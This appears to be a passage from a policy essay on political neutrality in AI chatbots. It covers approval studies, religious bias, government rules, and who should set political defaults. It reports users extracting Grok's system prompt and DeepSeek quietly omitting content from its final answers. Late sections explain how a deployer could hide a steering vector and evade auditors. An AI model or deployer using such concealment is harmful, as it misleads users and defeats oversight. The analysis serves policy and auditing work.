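Uniform and reflective neutrality require opposite things, so a developer who promises "neutrality" without saying which kind has promised very little. Users can also mistake avoidance for a position. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model gives the current share, the user may take that share as a recommendation.

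The researchers also examined which approaches models used in practice. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them. A model that gives several viewpoints on every question can make a basic right look like one option among many. Someone has to decide which questions are open to debate, and the researchers describe their own choices as subjective.

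### Can both sides approve of the same answer?

Stray and colleagues reply that a useful kind of neutrality is achievable. In their view, the purpose of neutrality is to keep people on both sides willing to trust the same source, so a neutral answer is one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

They let s₁ and s₂ stand for the average approval from each side. They first discard any answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. Of the rest, they choose the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Suppose these are the approval scores in the tax example, on a scale from 0 to 1:

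| Answer | Voters who would abolish the tax | Voters who would keep it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 4% figure | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Leaves out the figure | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.686 |
| Argues for abolition | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.695 |

No answer beats another, so equal approval selects the one with the smallest gap, which leaves out the figure. Choosing the most popular answer would favor the one-sided one, because 70% of the voters are on that side. Equal approval protects the minority from this, but with these numbers it also rewards the model for omitting a relevant fact.

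The researchers tested their definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, with 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Each person stated a position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. A score of 0.5 means people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means they agreed. The "balanced" answer gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging tradeoffs.

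| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

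The balanced answer scored only 0.06 lower on each side than an answer that argued for that side. It also came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can accept the same answer about it, and an ordinary prompt was enough to produce one.

Grok shows why equal scores aren't enough. Liberals and conservatives gave it almost the same average score, but both liked the balanced answer better. Grok's answers also pleased liberals much more on abortion and conservatives much more on deportation, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. A test that measured only the average gap would have rated Grok as highly as the balanced answer.

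The approval was modest, with a score of 0.68, slightly below "agree". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side. The researchers attribute such drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote about school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

It is not known whether equal approval encourages accuracy. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models toward the truth. That may work for false claims, but readers can't easily notice when an answer leaves out a fact. The researchers chose issues that depend mainly on values and left factual disputes for later work. Their result is therefore stronger for questions of value, such as whether the inheritance tax is just, than for factual beliefs, such as the belief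 that most families pay it.

### When balance is unfair

Some critics don't want balance even if it is possible. In the Post's test, Gemini argued both sides of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest. If neutrality means giving each side equal space, Gemini's answer was a success, but it also makes conquest look like a normal policy option. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that harm to vulnerable groups worries her more.

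The objection is more serious when one side has more power. If a law already disadvantages a group, an answer that gives equal weight to keeping and changing the law may help to keep it. Hall also warns that neutral answers can reinforce the status quo. Stray and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's version of this argument, that treating both sides the same under oppression reproduces the oppression. They reply that equal approval gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, that favoring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that people often disagree about which side has more power.

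Their second reply is the most convincing, because a model can't correct the beliefs of people who have stopped using it. The first is weaker, because equal approval gives extra weight to people who hold a minority opinion, and they may not belong to a disadvantaged minority. On a question about the rights of a small religious group, nearly everyone on both sides may be outside the group, so the approval scores would barely reflect what its members think.

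Someone must also decide which opinions count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing k positions to represent a population of n people, so that any group with similar views and at least n/k members is guaranteed representation. With k = 2, a group needs half the population, so the 30% who want to keep the inheritance tax have no guarantee. With k = 4, a group needs only a quarter, so the 30% are guaranteed representation. The choice of k can therefore determine whether a model mentions a minority's view at all.

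### Religion as the hard case

Religion is harder to treat neutrally than taxes because there are far more than two sides, and a model can't settle most of their central claims by looking up a fact. Two studies from May 2026 address whether models should treat all faiths alike and whether leaving religion out is neutral. Most of the researchers work at religious universities, mainly Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Latter-day Saint church.

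In Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, a simulated user told 20 models about having belonged to one group for life and now feeling drawn to another. The study covered 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 possible switches. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1, strongly discouraging, to 7, strongly encouraging. For each model, the researchers then calculated

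asymmetry = average of |J − L| over all groups

where J is the average rating when the user wants to join a group and L is the average when the user wants to leave it. A model that encourages every switch equally scores zero, and so does one that discourages every switch equally. The researchers consider both positions defensible.

No model scored zero. On average, the models favored Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs and disfavored Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Claude models tended to discourage switching, while the others tended to encourage it. The average for Buddhism was about even only because the models disagreed. Of the six that the researchers examined most closely, four disfavored it and two favored it. This is a problem for neutrality through diversity, because a person who asks one chatbot for advice gets that chatbot's slant, whatever the average is.

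Israelsen and colleagues don't call every difference a bias. Some religions don't accept converts, and some demand much more of their members or affect family life more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report that leaving is psychologically very hard. That warning could be useful, and it would be fair if Claude gave it about every group that is as hard to leave. Claude's remark to a Catholic that "many people romanticize Buddhism" is harder to defend, unless Claude also asks Buddhists whether they are romanticizing Catholicism.

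The study measured differences in treatment but not the reasons for them, so it can't separate fair warnings from prejudice. A further test could describe a group's practices without naming the group, then add the name and see whether the advice changes.

Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, studied whether models leave religion out of their answers. They asked 27 models 150 questions that didn't mention religion, on subjects such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of the answers contained any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, people on average said that "maybe" they would expect such a reference.

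The gap comes partly from the study's design. The researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. The survey also asked about conversations between two ordinary people, who may talk about religion more freely than a machine should. The scoring also seems stricter than the rule, since one published answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor" but counts as having no religious content.

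Still, leaving a topic out isn't automatically neutral. If a model suggests that a grieving person see a therapist or a friend, but never a priest or an imam, its advice favors some kinds of help over others. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but someone who has never considered religious support won't notice that it's missing. Wingate and colleagues don't interpret their results as evidence of hostility to religion, but they say that secularism "is not necessarily neutrality".

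This argument fails for the researchers' own example. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years. The researchers list this as an omission because the answer didn't mention creation stories or creationist views. The answer was complete by the standard of accuracy. A user who wants to know what different faiths teach can ask, and adding creationism to a factual answer would suggest that the age is in doubt.

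Advice on grief is different because there is no single correct answer to preserve. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could mention religious support as one option, or ask whether the user wants it. Either approach respects both religious and secular users better than a fixed push in one direction. A religious-to-secular steering vector can't do this alone, because at zero strength the model still usually leaves religion out, and at any other fixed strength the vector pushes the answers to all users in the same direction.

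## Who should decide a model's political defaults?

Every model has a default response to political questions, even if it is to refuse. Today the company that trains a model sets its default, governments restrict it to varying degrees, and whoever runs the model can change it with a prompt or a steering vector. The main candidates for making the decision are the developer, the government, a representative sample of the public, the individual user, and a market in which people choose among models with declared leanings.

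### The developer, and what happened to Grok

The case for letting the developer decide is mostly practical. The developer knows how it trained the model, can test each version before release and can correct a mistake for every user at once. It can also publish its rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a readable, revisable text gives more people "something concrete to examine, question, and improve". Published rules at least let users tell whether a slanted answer breaks the company's policy or follows from it.

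The main objection is that a company's owner can change the political answers of a popular chatbot overnight. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users got Grok to display its instructions and found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

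In July 2025, a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered misinformation. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix. The next day, Grok answered low birth rates. The New York Times's *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) compared successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By July 11, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left. So even an owner who edits the prompt directly may not move all of a model's answers in the same direction.

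Outsiders could trace many of these changes because xAI had made them through plain-language instructions. Users got Grok to repeat the February instruction, and anyone could read the July ones on GitHub. If xAI had used a steering vector instead, outsiders would have had only the changed answers and Musk's posts as evidence.

### The US government as a customer

One argument for letting a government decide is that voters can remove it, unlike a company's owner, and another is that it can enforce its decisions. But the people in power might define neutrality in their own favor. In the United States, the federal government has so far set political standards mainly for the models it buys.

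*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

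Under that exception, a vendor could supply a model with a slant and still comply by disclosing it, but a hidden political steering vector would break the rule. The order's definition of neutrality is itself one-sided. DEI is the only dogma it names, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a model that summarizes research on discrimination is being truthful or ideological.

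The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies. Under Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. It may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any controls a reseller has added to the developer's model. Vought lists fine-tuning and filters as examples of such controls. Steering vectors aren't listed, but an agency could still ask about them because the list only gives examples.

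The guidance sets no test or passing score for neutrality. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had to update their policies by March 11, 2026, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Two large federal buyers issued their own terms in the fall of 2026. The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for many agencies, dropped most of the language about neutrality. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon followed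 the order more closely. In its memo, it calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language for enforcing the two principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

Critics prefer the softer version but think officials could still abuse it. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that "ideological content" can mean very different things to different people. An official could label a view ideological and refuse to work with a company whose model expresses it.

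The penalties depend on the contract. Under the executive order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the principles must pay to remove its model. The General Services Administration's terms cap that cost at 25% of the value of the affected order. This gives vendors a reason to comply, and if they sell the same model to everyone, the government's preferences may also shape the model that private users get.

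### China's rules for public services

China's central government decides on political content directly and doesn't claim to be neutral. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. They also require providers to prevent discrimination based on faith, ethnicity and sex.

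The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and they can have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

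A national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns the rules into tests. It took effect in November 2025. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, including political ones. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions.

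Users who see only a model's final answer may not notice that political defaults have shaped it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused sensitive questions outright. More often, its final answer omitted material that had appeared in its reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that could mobilize people.

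Enforcement has become stricter in 2026, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to labeling requirements and new industry-specific rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulators sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labeling violations. Those penalties concerned the labels on AI-generated content, not a chatbot's political answers.

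### Europe's rules on influence

The European Union regulates some of the ways people use models to influence others, through two main laws. It doesn't require models to be politically neutral.

The AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that describes one party's tax plan a little more warmly than another's would probably not be banned, because significant harm would be hard to show.

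The act also classifies systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" as high-risk, along with those meant to influence how people vote. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A campaign's persuasion bot would qualify, but a general assistant with an accidental slant would not, because nobody intends it to affect votes. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but, as Mills reports, the EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date covers election systems.

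The act's transparency duties did take effect in August 2026. A chatbot must make clear that it is an AI, but the operator doesn't have to disclose a political slant.

The second law covers political advertising and has applied in full since October 2025. Paid political messages must carry a label naming the sponsor and the election they relate to. Advertisers may not target people online by profiling their political opinions or religion. The law exempts personal opinions. National authorities enforce it and can impose fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. A party that pays for a steered chatbot to promote its candidate could fall under these rules, but a company that slants its own assistant without a client paying for it probably wouldn't.

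### Asking the public

A representative group of citizens has a better claim to speak for users than a company does, and less reason than a government to protect whoever is in power. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with an Anthropic model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI.

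The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. A program then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted and scored each statement:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

This protects the smaller group. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 90% of A and 40% of B support a statement. About 73% of all participants agree with it, but its consensus score is only 0.36. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a rule needed the support of at least 72% of each group to pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, but the formula addresses much of that objection, at least for groups large enough for the program to find.

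The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas. The public's rules placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

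The political results were more modest. Neither model leaned more liberal or conservative than the other, though the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every political group, apparently because it refused more often to give opinions. But it was more likely to settle factual disputes. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

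The consensus score also limits what the public can decide. A rule can't pass if the two groups strongly disagree about it, yet people most want to know who chose the default on topics like abortion and immigration. The participants agreed that a chatbot should be impartial, but someone else still has to choose among rival definitions of "neutral". Huang and colleagues made many other choices themselves, including the cutoff, the moderation rules and the 21 statements that started the process. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between rules.

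OpenAI tried a lighter version in *Collective alignment* (2025). It surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed some of the rules they disagreed with. A survey like this can expose a rule that few people support. But OpenAI still chose what to ask and which objections to accept, so the process was closer to consultation than to a public decision.

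### Letting users choose

If a model will have a slant anyway, the person who reads its answers has a strong claim to choose it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model: one that presents the full range of reasonable answers, one that can adopt a chosen perspective, and one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. The second is closest to a slider for a model's politics. Personal value profiles have shown some promise. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used vectors and a prompt to make a small model's advice fit individual Americans much better, though its reasoning got worse.

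The main objection to user choice is that people may choose a model that never challenges them. OpenAI raised this problem in 2023, when it promised users more control but warned that unlimited customization could produce models that amplify whatever people already believe. User choice also doesn't remove the need for a default. Many people never open a settings menu, so whoever sets the slider's starting point still decides for them. And a setting for political tone shouldn't change the facts, so a conservative and a socialist who ask what share of estates pay an inheritance tax should get the same figure.

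A market of openly partisan models would work more like the newspaper market. Readers could compare models, and no single owner would control what everyone sees. This requires accurate labels and real alternatives. A company can mislabel its models even when it is sincere. For example, xAI advertises its lack of bias, but Americans in both parties perceived a strong slant in its models. Alternatives are hard to create because training a leading model from scratch costs far more than starting a magazine. Open-weight models lower that barrier, since a small group can adapt one to its own outlook.

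Different parties should probably handle different parts of the decision. A developer could set the default under published rules, a representative group of the public could review those rules, and users could knowingly override the default. Government seems best suited to requiring honesty about the arrangement, since its own definitions of neutrality change with whoever holds power.

### Someone who steers a downloaded model

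None of these arrangements controls what a person does with a model on their own computer. A developer's rules shape the weights, and their influence can last. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 appeared in several languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its output. But people who have the weights can try to undo it. In 2025 the company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and released the result for anyone to download.

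The law mostly leaves private use alone.

| Rule | Steering a downloaded model for private use | Offering a steered model to the public |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | Not covered | Covered only in sales to federal agencies |
| China's measures | Not covered | Covered in mainland China |
| EU ban on manipulation | Not covered | Covered if significant harm is likely |
| EU high-risk rules | Not covered | Covered from December 2027 if the aim is to influence votes |
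| EU advertising law | Not covered | Covered if it carries political advertising |

Private use here means the output stays with the user. If the user posts it online, the ordinary laws on defamation, fraud and election offenses apply, as they would to text the user wrote without a model.

China's standard comes closest to regulating models on personal devices. It requires providers of such models to check the output against a list of keywords, update that list whenever the device is online, and have users activate the models through official channels. This can work for a phone maker's built-in assistant. But these controls are part of the provider's software, not the model, so they are absent when a user downloads the weights and runs them in a program like saklas.

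In the United States, Vought's guidance doesn't require agencies to apply the neutrality terms to free open-source models, but advises them to check such models before use. The EU could treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold for this at one-third of the computation used in the original training. A steering vector takes minutes to make and uses far less computation than that.

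A developer could prevent local steering only by restricting the release of weights, and it is too late to do that for models people have already downloaded. Restricting release would also stop researchers from examining a model's political directions and leave everyone else dependent on the defaults of a few companies.

### Duties to disclose and to allow audits

Rules can more realistically cover deployers, the people and companies that offer a model to others, because regulators can find them through a name, a website or an app store listing. A simple rule would require deployers to disclose any deliberate change to the model's political answers, the intended direction of that change, and whether users can switch it off.

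Such a duty should apply to the purpose of a change, whatever the technique. If a law mentioned only steering vectors, a deployer could easily avoid it. A layer in a neural network often ends by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a bias term, to its result:

output = W·x + b

A deployer who wants to add αv at that layer can store b + αv as the new bias term. The model then behaves exactly as if someone were steering it at a fixed strength, but the program contains no steering step. A law could also mention system prompts and fine-tuning, but it might not cover the next technique.

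An auditor with access to the deployer's servers could look for all of these. Comparing the model's files with the developer's original would reveal a changed bias term, but not a vector that a separate program adds while the model runs, so the auditor needs to see the software and its settings as well as the weights. The vector can be a 16-kilobyte file, as in Outcry, so a dishonest deployer could remove it before an inspection and restore it afterward.

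The existing purchasing rules are a start. Agencies can already ask resellers about added controls, and the General Services Administration's seven-day deadline for reporting changes would catch some changes made after the first check. Both rely on vendors to tell the truth. Vendors under contract at least face consequences for lying, and there is no equivalent for a free app run by an anonymous developer.

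Disclosure would also help only some users. In randomized experiments, warnings made a chatbot less persuasive but didn't remove its effect. A label has to be specific. Readers learn much more from "This service adjusts its answers on politics toward the left" than from "AI can make mistakes".

### Can outsiders detect steering from the output?

One paragraph can't reveal whether a model was steered, because a slanted prompt, a fine-tuned model or a human writer could produce the same words. Many answers together can show a slant. Suppose the original model favors the left in half of its answers, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a modified version, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

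n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two versions' shares of left-leaning answers. If steering raises the share from 50% to 60%, the auditor needs about 380 answers from each. If it raises the share to 52%, the number is about 9,800. Large slants are therefore cheap to find, while small ones require an effort that a deployer might notice.

A more general test checks whether a service is running the model it names. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the text from commercial services with text from Meta's original Llama weights. Their method detected various changes with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of only ten samples per prompt. They tested 31 services in summer 2024, and 11 gave output that differed from the original model's.

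Most of those differences may not have been political, because services often compress a model to save money, and this also changes its output. An auditor can use the test to decide where to look, then ask political questions to see whether the difference leans in a political direction. The test also requires the original model for comparison, but Outcry withholds the name of its base model, and OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading GPT models.

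A deployer could also evade the test by steering selectively. If a topic gate like Outcry's limited the steering to certain topics, an audit that asked only general questions would miss it. Models already adapt their answers to who seems to be asking, and a program could switch the vector off for anyone who sends a familiar questionnaire. Auditors would do better to use many accounts and send requests that look like those of ordinary users. Even then, it would be easier to show that a model is slanted than to show why.

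Labels on AI-generated text don't solve this problem. A watermark, which is a hidden mark in the text, can show that a model wrote it, but not which way someone steered the model. People who run a model locally can also leave the watermark out.

### Limits on hosted steering

Websites such as Neuronpedia let visitors steer a model on the site's own servers, so the host can log each vector, limit its strength or block it. Blocking features by label would work poorly, since a feature's label often doesn't match its effect. The host could instead compare each new vector with known political directions. That would catch obvious copies, but vectors meant to improve truthfulness have also shifted models' political answers, so the host would have to test the steered model's output too.

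A ban on political vectors would mostly inconvenience students and researchers, since determined propagandists could download the model and steer it themselves. It makes more sense for a host to attach the steering settings to any conversation a visitor shares. People could still experiment, and anyone who opened a shared link would see that the answer was steered, though a screenshot could leave the settings out.

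### The free-speech objection

A partisan chatbot may be a form of expression, like a partisan newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the US Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. A law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral would face the same objection. It would also need an official definition of neutrality, and the federal government has struggled to write one even for its own purchases.

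American courts haven't settled how far this protection extends to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The same year, a federal judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI-generated election content on free-speech grounds. People who write or publish with a model have their own rights, whether or not the model's output is protected.

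Disclosure duties restrict speech less, because the speaker can still say anything. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A law requiring every citizen to disclose that a steered model helped write a leaflet could be struck down for similar reasons, and nobody could enforce it.

The case for disclosure is stronger when a company serves a modified model to many people who think it is unmodified. Courts are generally more willing to let the government make companies state plain facts about a commercial product than opinions about it. "We changed this model's answers on immigration" is a fact the company knows, whereas "This model is biased" is a judgment. A government that could force companies to print that judgment would have a new way to punish those whose chatbots it dislikes.
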